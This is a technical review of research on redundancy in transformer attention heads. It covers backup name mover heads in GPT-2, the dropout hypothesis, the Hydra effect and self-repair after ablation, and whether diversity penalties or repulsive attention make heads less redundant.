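Wang and colleagues found the first well-documented backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

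Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name mover heads, carry out most of the last step by attending from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copying that name to the output. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They seem to copy names in general. When the researchers fed single names through the heads' value and output matrices, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

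The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the right name. The researchers picked the eight with the most direct influence after the knockout and called them backup name mover heads.

In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resembled the name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. One attended mostly to the first "John" and copied that, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses, which also led it to copy "John". Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, some backup heads move names even when no heads have been removed, so at least some of them do more than compensate for missing heads.

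Wang and colleagues suspected dropout of causing backup heads because it trains a model to work when some of its parts fail. They did not test the idea.

### What GPT-2's dropout removes

GPT-2 applies dropout in more than one place, and in one of them it can silence a name mover. Ordinary dropout might therefore cause backup heads, even though it almost never removes a whole head's output.

Dropout on the output of an attention layer should have little effect. A head's contribution to the score for "Mary" is spread over the 768 entries of the residual stream. If the spread is even, dropping a tenth of the entries at random and scaling up the rest changes the contribution by a standard deviation of only

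$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9}\cdot\frac{1}{768}} \approx 1.2\%$$

By contrast, ordinary dropout on the attention weights at a rate of 0.1 works much like head dropout at 0.1 for a head that attends mainly to one word. A name mover puts more than half of its attention on a single word, such as "Mary". One time in ten, dropout sets that weight to zero, and the head then copies almost nothing of the word.

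If the three name movers lose that weight independently, at least one of them loses it 27% of the time, but all three lose it only 0.1% of the time. Training with dropout should therefore reward a later head that fills in for one missing name mover, but it much less often trains the model to replace all three, as the experiment required. This makes the dropout hypothesis plausible for heads that concentrate their attention and less plausible for heads that spread it widely.

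Some evidence also comes from networks without attention heads. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that in small feed-forward networks that learned three simple logic tasks, the effective number of features fell by up to 50% as the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9. The proposed explanation is that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. The drop was smaller in wider networks. If heads behave the same way, dropout may have less effect on larger models, which have more spare capacity.

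### Compensation in models trained without dropout

One test is to look for compensation in models trained without dropout. An early candidate was GPT-Neo, an open model with a version about the size of GPT-2 small. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the GPT-2 study, gave it ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Four heads in layer 6 showed the attention pattern of induction heads. Ablating one of them raised the loss, while ablating the other three lowered it. But when the first head had already been ablated, ablating the other three raised the loss.

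Those three heads had become useful even though their outputs could not have changed, since all four heads are in the same layer. Conmy guessed that the model used their outputs differently in the two situations. His overall impression, shared in a forum comment, was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less.

The "lesser extent" is weak evidence that dropout contributes, because GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 in other ways. In the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, one participant said from memory that GPT-Neo's developers had not used dropout, and described the model as very unusual for its size. Most of its later layers seem to add little to its predictions. It also appears to solve the name task mainly through its feed-forward blocks, so name movers and their backups may matter less regardless of dropout.

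McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) provided much stronger evidence in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout of activations or layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one layer's attention output at a time with the same layer's output from other prompts, using 15 replacements for each output.

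One study compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with its total effect, which also includes the changes that removing the layer causes in later layers. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also deprive later layers of information they need.

Later layers were making up part of the loss. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. To measure the whole response to removing layer *m*, they added up the changes in direct effect (DE) in every later attention layer and feed-forward block:

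$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l>m} \Delta \text{DE}(\text{attention}_l) + \sum_{l\ge m} \Delta \text{DE}(\text{feed-forward}_l)$$

The second sum starts at *m* because each feed-forward block comes after the attention in its layer. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had added 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by about 0.3 after compensation.

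Part of the 70% comes from feed-forward blocks rather than from heads taking over. Some of these blocks normally push down the model's preferred answer, and they do so less when the attention layer promoting that answer is removed. This effect accounted for a growing share of the response in deeper layers, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. The experiment also removed whole layers, so it does not identify which heads compensated or whether the same ones did so on every prompt.

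McGrath and colleagues wrote that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis, and they did disprove the general version, which says that compensation requires dropout. But experiments on a different model can't show whether GPT-2 would have had the same backup heads if OpenAI had trained it without dropout.

The 5% loss in GPT-2 is a share of the total gap between two names, while the 30% loss in Chinchilla is a share of what one layer contributed. The two results therefore don't show that GPT-2, with dropout, repairs 95% of the damage and Chinchilla, without it, only 70%. The models, tasks and replacement outputs also differed.

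Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model, and found self-repair in many of the later layers. Their models included GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, and Pythia, a family of open models trained without it. Singh and colleagues found that duplicate heads also formed without dropout in their small network.

Their results cannot show how much dropout adds, because self-repair varied so much. For a single head, it ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. That variation, along with the other differences between the two families, could easily hide a moderate effect of dropout.

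### Natural dropout

Chinchilla's ability to compensate for missing parts is puzzling if developers did not train it to do so. No one removes its layers in normal use, so this ability looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that something like dropout happens on its own during training. If updates occasionally break a component, a model that can compensate will have a lower loss, so training may favour that ability. They called this "natural dropout" and stressed that it was speculation.

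Attention heads sometimes stop performing a function during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started moving names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, weakened towards the end of training just as another head began to do the same. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

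This fits the conjecture but does not establish it, because the order of events could be reversed. A second head could have learned the original head's function first, leaving the original free to do something else. Tigges and colleagues suggested that self-repair might help keep performance stable, but left the mechanism to future work.

A bigger problem is that such breaks seem rare. The name-moving head copied names for roughly 12,000 training steps before it stopped. With dropout of 0.1 on attention weights, it would have lost its attention to the right name in about a tenth of the relevant cases throughout. A backup that does nothing while the main head works gets no training signal during that time, so a single break every few thousand steps would train it very slowly. Shorter breaks may be common, since the saved checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart and would have missed them.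 Measuring how often individual heads fail from one step to the next would directly test natural dropout.

### Compensation as a side effect

Models may compensate for an ablation without having been trained for robustness. Several mechanisms that are useful in the intact model, or that follow from its arithmetic, also reduce the ablation's effect.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounted for at least 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. It reduced the model's loss by making the model less likely to mistakenly repeat words.

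In the name task, the same head lowers the score for the right answer, "Mary", because the name movers predict it and it already appears in the sentence. When the name movers are ablated, the head has less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the total change in contributions after the ablation. Two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39%.

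The backup heads, by contrast, copy names rather than suppress them. They attend to a name less when the name movers have already copied it, and more once the name movers are removed. To test whether the backup heads detect "Mary" in the name movers' output, McDougall and colleagues removed the part of that output that directly raises the score for "Mary" from the input to the later heads' queries. This changed little for most backup heads, so they must be responding largely to some other signal, which the researchers did not identify.

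Copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia models, but more weakly than in GPT-2. This difference doesn't establish that dropout strengthens copy suppression, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to read words in and to write predictions out, whereas Pythia uses two separate ones. McDougall and colleagues suggested that sharing a matrix may encourage copy suppression, because it makes a model inclined to repeat the current word.

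Normalisation, the rescaling before the final readout, is another source of apparent repair. If an ablation changes the size of the residual stream from *S* to *S′*, Rushing and Nanda show that, with no other response, the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose that logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes the stream 2% smaller, so *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation has offset 0.29 of the 0.5 without any other component changing its output.

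Replacing one head's output in a small Pythia model with its output on other text shrank the residual stream on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing it with the head's average output shrank the stream on 99% of them. Heads in Pythia's last layer also showed self-repair, even though no attention or feed-forward layer follows them.

Rushing and Nanda also found that individual neurons in feed-forward blocks oppose a head less when it is removed. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and its output causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that helped varied with the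 text. For one Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

None of these mechanisms explains why several heads can do the same job in turn. Rushing and Nanda proposed the iterative inference hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. For example, an early layer might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and clears the signal, so later heads don't copy it again. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head copies the name.

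They found some support for this in GPT-2. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started moving names. Some heads in other models also did less when the researchers added the heads' own output to their input, as they would if that output marked a job as done. But the researchers had the impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired in this way, so the hypothesis may apply only to some jobs.

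The structure of the training data may explain why a model has several ways to reach the same answer. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained two identical transformers, each on a different set of artificial sequences. In one set, a hidden topic influenced every segment of a sequence, so each segment gave separate evidence about the topic. The other set had similar surface statistics but no shared topic. The Hydra effect was significantly stronger in the model trained with shared topics. In larger models, the effect also appeared after training on an artificial grammar, but not after training on simple word-sequence statistics.

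Dropout cannot explain a difference between two models trained in the same way on different data. The experiments are better evidence than the theory behind them. Its main theorem on the Hydra effect implies that removing one of two components with separate evidence would not lower the right answer's score at all on average, but the compensation in Chinchilla was only partial. The theorem also assumes that extra evidence has diminishing returns, which is close to assuming that the model can spare some of it.

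### Whether compensation is already there before the ablation

Most of these explanations describe a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues instead that later components have a fixed tendency to counteract earlier ones, and that an ablation reveals this tendency without triggering any special response.

The evidence comes mainly from four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers adjusted them by degrees. If a core neuron's activation is *a*(*x*) on the original statement and *a*(*x′*) on its partner, they set it to

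$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a(x)-a(x')\big)$$

At a dose of λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. For example, if a neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a dose of 0 sets it to 5. A standard ablation sets the activation to zero, which on the true statement is a dose of about −1.7. This does more than delete the signal, because it also pushes towards the wrong answer.

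The researchers then measured how much each later component *r* contributed to the right answer at each dose. They call these components directions, and most are single neurons or parts of a head's output. The contributions roughly followed a straight line, or affine law:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here *own* is a component's contribution when the core carries no signal either way, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes less to the right answer when the core contributes more. For example, one neuron in Gemma, a Google model, lowered the margin for the right answer by 1.42 on true statements in the intact model. With the core set to its opposite value, the same neuron raised the margin by 0.47.

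Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights, which contributed less when the core contributed more, and the other 16 contributed more when the core did. The responses were gradual, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then jump. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. The same tendencies were present in the base models before chat training, so pretraining produced them.

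The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 small by adjusting two of the three name movers. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where they could respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

| GPT-2 head (layer.head) | Role in the name task | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Copy suppression | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
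| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |

Two other backup heads showed no measurable response. The tenth head, which also works against the right name, had a curved response that became linear when the researchers adjusted head 10.7 along with the name movers. The copy-suppressing head had by far the steepest slope, which supports the view that much of the compensation in this task comes from heads opposing the right name less.

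The law still allows for backup heads, because a head with a negative slope can help the right answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the main heads raised a backup head's contribution from +0.07 to +0.21. If that removal counts as a dose of 0, the head fits a line with an own contribution of 0.21 and a slope of −0.14. It is a counterweight by this definition, but it is also a backup head, because it helps the right answer at both doses and helps more when the main heads are missing.

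The experiment shows that compensation in these tasks is mostly gradual and results from connections that are always active. It doesn't explain why training produced those connections. Dropout could be one reason, since a model trained with it benefits if later heads do more when earlier ones write less.

### Why estimates of normalisation differ

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked to normalisation, compared with about 30% in Rushing and Nanda's study. The two figures measure different things, so they need not conflict.

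First, the interventions differ. Deleting a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, whereas swapping in the signal for the opposite answer made it larger in some cases. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* says that its result does not carry over to deletion.

Second, Rushing and Nanda measured the effect on the model's whole logit, whereas the 4.5% is about the contributions of three neurons. Scaling everything up by 2% adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.01 to a neuron's contribution of 0.5. Normalisation can therefore make up for much of the loss of a head while explaining almost none of the change in any one neuron's contribution.

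The 30% figure is also rough. It is the average share of the ablated head's direct effect over the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Rushing and Nanda limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100%, so any token where normalisation made the damage worse counts as zero. They presented the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. The 30% is still the more relevant of the two figures for experiments that delete heads.

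### An experiment that would decide the matter

Liu and colleagues have already pretrained matched sets of Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several levels of dropout. They compared the models' language skills and how easily the models could be edited, but not how the models respond to losing heads. Ablating heads in these models would be a first test that takes little compute.

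A fuller test would train models of GPT-2 small's size in four ways: without dropout, with dropout of 0.1 on attention weights only, with the same dropout on layer outputs only, and with it on both. Everything else would stay the same, including the order of the training text. Each version would need several random starting points, because heads can take on different roles from one run to the next. Dropout also changes how quickly a model learns, so the test should compare models at equal loss as well as after equal amounts of training.

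The experimenter would then find the name movers in each model afresh and remove one of them, followed by all of them, with the final normalisation held fixed. The important measure is how much later name-copying heads increase their contributions, as a share of what the removed heads had contributed:

$$B = \frac{\sum_{\text{later copying heads}} \Delta\text{DE}}{\text{DE of the removed heads}}$$

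Copy-suppressing heads and feed-forward blocks would need separate totals. Otherwise, a change in how strongly they oppose the right answer could look like a change in backup heads.

If Wang and colleagues' guess is right, *B* should be clearly higher with dropout. Based on the calculation for GPT-2, most of the increase should come from dropout on attention weights, and it should be larger when one name mover is missing than when all of them are. If *B* is about the same in all four versions, GPT-2's backup heads probably have the same origin as the compensation in Chinchilla and Pythia. The most likely result seems to be some backup in every model and more in those trained with dropout on attention weights.

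## Do penalties that push heads apart make them less redundant?

A diversity penalty reliably lowers the measured similarity between attention heads, but little evidence shows that it makes them less redundant. Only one of the studies below removed heads after such training, and it removed them one at a time. Penalties improved translation in two studies and lowered accuracy in several other settings. The results may be mixed partly because some penalties can fall to zero while the heads still perform the same function.

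### Disagreement regularisation

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, proposed three penalties for translation models. The subspace penalty compares the heads' value vectors *V*. The position penalty compares their attention patterns *A*. The output penalty compares *O* = *AV*, which is each head's weighted average of its values before the output projection. For a layer of *H* heads:

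$$P_{\text{subspace}} = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g,h}\cos(V^g, V^h)$$

$$P_{\text{position}} = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g,h}\sum_{i,j} A^g_{ij}\,A^h_{ij}$$

$$P_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g,h}\cos(O^g, O^h)$$

Training adds the penalty to the usual translation loss with a weight of 1. The penalty's sums also compare each head with itself, which affects how to interpret the results.

Suppose two heads attend to three words, and both give the words the value vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). At first both heads use the attention weights (0.8, 0.2, 0), so they are exact duplicates. All four overlaps in the position penalty equal 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the penalty, which is their average, is also 0.68. Then one head's weights change to (0, 0.2, 0.8). Its overlap with the other head falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the position penalty falls to (0.68 + 0.68 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.36. The heads' outputs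 are now (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.38, so the output penalty falls from 1 to 0.69.

| The two heads | Subspace penalty | Position penalty | Output penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Attending to different words | 1 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Both spreading attention evenly | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Exact duplicates, one with its signs reversed | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

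Spreading attention evenly gives the lowest position penalty in the table, even though the heads are still duplicates and neither focuses on a particular word. In the last row, one head's value matrix and output projection are both multiplied by −1. The two changes cancel, so the head's contribution to the layer's output stays the same, but the subspace and output penalties drop to 0.

Li and colleagues first applied the penalties to the encoder of a Chinese-to-English model with eight heads per layer.

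| Penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 24.13 |
| Subspace | 24.64 |
| Position | 24.42 |
| Output | 24.78 |
| Subspace and position | 24.38 |
| Subspace and output | 24.73 |
| All three | 24.60 |

Every penalty helped on its own, but no combination beat the output penalty alone. The researchers suggested that the penalties guide the heads in overlapping ways, so that combining them adds little and makes training harder.

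Using the output penalty throughout the model raised BLEU to 24.85 for Chinese to English and from 27.64 to 28.51 for English to German. The same change raised the scores of a larger model, with 16 heads per layer, by 0.52 and 0.70. The smaller model with the penalty roughly matched the larger one without it and trained almost twice as fast.

### What the penalties changed inside the model

Li and colleagues also measured disagreement in the trained encoders. Their score is $e^{-P}$, which approaches 1 as the penalty approaches 0.

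| Score | No penalty | Subspace penalty | Position penalty | Output penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 0.882 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.989 |
| Position | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.219 | 0.006 |
| Output | 0.881 | 0.935 | 0.882 | 0.997 |

Each penalty raised its own score. The heads' outputs were already perpendicular on average in the ordinary model, and the output penalty made them point away from one another. With eight heads, the comparisons of each head with itself add 1/8 to the penalty, so perpendicular outputs would score $e^{-1/8}$ = 0.882, almost exactly what the ordinary model scored. The output penalty raised the score to 0.997. A score near 1 requires an average cosine of about −1/7 between different heads, the lowest average possible for eight vectors. The researchers instead took the score to mean that the outputs had become almost perpendicular.

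We can infer little about redundancy from that starting point, because two heads' value vectors have no coordinates in common. The third entries of two heads' outputs pass through different output projections and can represent entirely different things. Two heads that learned the same job from different random weights would probably have a cosine near 0. Training can also push the cosine below 0 without changing what any head does, as in the last row of the toy example, and without lowering translation quality. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that the heads took on separate functions.

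The position scores are also hard to interpret, because the position penalty adds up overlaps over every word and so grows with the length of the sentence. On a 40-word sentence, eight heads that each attended to a single word, with no two attending to the same word, would have a penalty of 40/8 = 5, for a score of 0.007. Li and colleagues concluded from the same score that almost all heads attend to the same positions.

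With the position penalty, the score rose to 0.219, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.5. On a 25-word sentence, fully focused heads could not have a penalty below 3.1, while evenly spread attention gives a penalty of 1 at any length. At least some of the improvement probably came from heads spreading their attention over more words.

*Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a penalty on the covariance between heads' attention patterns. The paper warns that too strong a penalty can shrink the queries and keys towards zero, which makes attention uniform, and it adds a safeguard against this.

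### Repulsive attention

In *Repulsive Attention*, An, Lyu and colleagues (2020) changed how heads learn instead of adding a penalty to the loss. They took a Bayesian view, in which many settings of a head's parameters are plausible given the training data, some more than others. They treated each head as one sample from the distribution over these settings. Several samples describe a distribution better than one, but only if they differ.

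Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of head *i*, *L* the training loss and *M* the number of heads. A kernel measures how close two heads are:

$$\kappa_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2}{b}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical heads and approaches 0 for distant ones. Each head then moves in the direction

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\Big[-\kappa_{ij}\,\nabla_{\theta_j} L \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{2}{b}\,\kappa_{ij}\,(\theta_i-\theta_j)\Big]$$

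The gradient term lowers the loss using the gradients of all the heads, giving more weight to nearby heads. The $\theta_i-\theta_j$ term pushes head *i* away from head *j*, and α controls the strength of the push.

The researchers set *b* to the squared median distance between heads divided by log *M*, so two heads at the median distance have a kernel value of 1/*M*. In a layer of eight heads that are all this far apart, each head's update gives its own gradient a weight of 1 and the other seven heads' gradients a combined weight of 7/8. Nearly half of the gradient weight therefore comes from other heads, which could make the heads' functions more similar even as their parameters move apart.

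The table compares repulsive attention with ordinary training and with a diversity penalty. The diversity penalty was Li and colleagues' output penalty for the translation tasks and an older penalty on attention patterns for the classification tasks, which used a different kind of network. The ranges cover two versions of repulsive attention, one of which adds random noise to the updates.

| Task | Ordinary | Penalty | Repulsive |
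|---|---|---|---|
| Author's age from tweets (accuracy) | 81.5% | 81.3% | 81.8–82.6% |
| Star rating from Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.2–71.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 83.8% | 84.6% | 84.6–84.8% |
| German to English (BLEU) | 34.4 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.4 |

The output penalty's gain of 0.9 BLEU for English-to-German translation closely matches the gain Li and colleagues reported, so the improvement seems real. Some of the repulsive method's gain may not come from repulsion, because adding random noise to the updates without any repulsion raised German-to-English BLEU from 34.4 to 34.7, more than a third of the full improvement.

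Greater distance between heads did not reliably mean higher accuracy. On the sentence-pair task, the version with noise was the most accurate, but its heads' outputs were closer together than those of the model trained with the penalty. Applying repulsion only in the first layer gave 35.1 BLEU for German to English, almost the same as applying it in every layer. If the gain came from removing redundancy wherever it occurred, applying repulsion in the other layers should have helped more.

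An and colleagues also masked the heads of their English-to-German models one at a time. In the ordinary model, masking a head usually made little difference, and in many cases it improved the translations. In the repulsive model, masking a head usually did more damage and never seemed to help. This is the best evidence in this area that pushing heads apart reduces redundancy, because it directly measures how much the model needs each head. The result is consistent with the repulsive model having fewer duplicate, backup or idle heads, but this test can't show which of these became rarer.

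DropHead had the opposite effect in Zhou and colleagues' translation models, where removing the most important head did less damage after training with it. Both DropHead and repulsive attention improved BLEU, so a higher BLEU score doesn't show whether a training method has increased or reduced redundancy.

### Whether different-looking heads do different jobs

Heads can attend to different words and still fetch the same information. Because previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it, one head could read "Mary" from the name itself and another from the next word. Their attention patterns would not overlap, so the position penalty would count them as different, even though either head could replace the other.

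The distance between two heads' parameters can be misleading in the same way. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes its parameters but none of its attention scores, because the dot product of two vectors stays the same when both rotate together. Repulsive attention could therefore move two heads far apart in parameter space without changing what either attends to.

Conversely, heads that look alike can both be necessary. Two heads may attend to the same word but copy different facts about it. They may even write the same thing, if later layers need the sum of both. The heads in *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* roughly resemble the first case, since their keys are similar but their values are largely separate.

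A penalty can also push apart heads that work together without being redundant. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) distinguishes redundancy from coupling, in which two heads influence each other's learning. For example, one head might track a sentence's subject and another its object. In the paper's experiments, penalising strongly coupled pairs more heavily pushed such complementary heads apart, and the model did worse on tasks that needed both.

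There is a theoretical case for separation. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) treats the heads as several estimates of the same quantity. Averaging reduces error most when the estimates' errors are uncorrelated. With the size of each key matrix fixed, the best arrangement is

$$W_K^g\,(W_K^h)^\top = 0 \quad \text{for all } g \neq h$$

which means that no two heads' keys read from the same directions of the residual stream. This is possible whenever the heads' combined dimensions fit into the stream, as they just do in GPT-2 small, where 12 × 64 = 768.

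*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* also proposes that ordinary training moves heads towards this arrangement, but OLMo-2's checkpoints suggest otherwise. After 100 training steps, the heads in each layer shared fewer than five directions, so they were already close to the supposed optimum, and their keys then moved away from it. The theorem may hold for heads that all estimate one quantity, but a language model's heads do many different jobs, some of which may need the same information.

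### When penalties lower accuracy

*Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (Serov, Kuleshov and Zaytsev, 2026), a study of time series, gives the clearest example of a penalty that made heads less similar but also made the model worse. The researchers trained models to recognise eight hand gestures from motion-sensor readings. Each model had five heads, and each head weighted the readings differently to produce its own smoothed version of the movement. The main model first passes the readings through a small convolutional network that summarises neighbouring moments, while a simpler model omits this step. The researchers added a penalty on the cosine similarity between the heads' attention weights and measured the similarity of the most alike pair.

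| Model | Maximum similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.222 | 92.05% |
| Main model with penalty | 0.069 | 87.50% |
| Simpler model | 0.383 | 86.36% |
| Simpler model with penalty | 0.120 | 80.68% |

The penalty cut maximum similarity by more than two-thirds in both models and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Serov and colleagues concluded that the penalty had kept some heads distinct only by making them attend to uninformative noise. This is plausible, since a head pushed away from the useful moments still has to attend to something. They did not test the explanation by removing heads, and they reported only one penalty strength.

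The heads also overlapped less than their attention weights might suggest. Each head smoothed the movement to a different degree and passed it to a separate part of the network, so two heads that attended to the same moments could still extract different information, but the penalty counted them as redundant. Without the penalty, the main model had lower similarity between heads and higher accuracy than the simpler model. Diverse attention may be a by-product of a good model, in which case forcing heads apart would not improve the model.

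Penalties similarly hurt the performance of a text classifier. *Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention for Learning Supervised Text Representations* (Mehta, Rangwala and Ramakrishnan, 2019) tested two penalties on six datasets of reviews and news articles. The penalty on attention patterns lowered accuracy on all six, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The penalty on the cosine similarity of the heads' outputs, much like the one that worked best in translation, lowered it by 1.3 to 14.2 points.

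The classifier's structure may explain why the output penalty did so much more harm there. Its heads all average the same word vectors and have no value matrices of their own, so two heads can produce different outputs only by attending to different words, even if the same few words matter most. A transformer's heads can satisfy the penalty by changing the coordinates of their outputs, without changing which words they attend to. This may partly explain why the penalty did no harm in translation, but not why translation improved.

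The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. An and colleagues' classifiers also shared word vectors between heads, and a penalty on attention patterns improved two of their three tasks. That penalty and the one that Mehta and colleagues used on attention patterns have nearly the same form:

$$\lVert AA^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

Here each row of *A* holds one head's attention weights, *I* is the identity matrix, and the formula adds up the squares of all the entries. The penalty is lowest when heads never overlap and each attends to a single word. In the earlier two-head example, it is 1.13 for the duplicates, 1.11 for evenly spread attention and 0.21 for the separated heads. It therefore avoids rewarding diffuse attention but may make heads focus too narrowly. On Yelp reviews, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.9 points in An and colleagues' experiments and lowered it by 0.5 points in Mehta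 and colleagues' experiments, so its effect seems to depend on the details of the model.

Recent work on images suggests that a penalty may need other training signals alongside it. In *CARE*, Wen, Shao and Lei (2026) trained a model to recognise 200 bird species and to show which parts of the image supported its answer. One penalty reduced the similarity between heads' attention maps, and another made the four strongest heads focus on smaller areas. The researchers also trained the model to imitate a teacher, an extra network that used information from several layers.

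| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 74.1% |
| Penalties only | 73.4% |
| Teacher only | 78.3% |
| Both | 78.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the teacher. The penalties lowered accuracy by 0.7 points without the teacher and raised it by 0.2 points with it. That gain is small compared with the effect of halving or doubling the number of query vectors in the teacher, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

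The attention maps improved in some respects. When Wen and colleagues revealed the image piece by piece, starting with the areas the heads attended to most, the full method's confidence in the right species rose faster than the baseline's. When they deleted those areas instead, the full method did slightly worse than the baseline on birds and better on pets and dogs.

The ablation always used the two penalties together, so it can't isolate the effect of the diversity penalty. The main network was also frozen, so training could change where the heads attended but not their weights. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a penalty makes explanations clearer than of whether it changes what heads do.

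### Subtracting attention instead of penalising similarity

The Differential Transformer, a modified architecture, reduces overlap between heads without any penalty. Each head computes two attention patterns and subtracts one from the other:

$$\left[\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) - \lambda\,\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]V$$

The model learns λ during training. The subtraction mostly cancels a word's weight when both patterns give the word similar weight. If only the second pattern attends to a word, the word's final weight is negative, which ordinary attention does not allow.

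*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) compares a differential transformer with a standard one. The researchers trained the differential transformer themselves because its designers had not released their trained models. Its heads overlapped less than the standard transformer's in both their attention patterns and their outputs. The researchers compared outputs using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs that produce similar outputs in one head also do so in another. Reversing or rotating a head's coordinates does not change this score, so it avoids the main weakness of the cosine comparisons in translation models.

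A differential head is wider than a standard one, so a model of a given size has fewer of them. Kong and colleagues found that training a standard transformer with fewer, wider heads did not reduce its redundancy, although fewer heads might be expected to overlap less. They suggested that the subtraction gives each differential head more flexible control over its attention.

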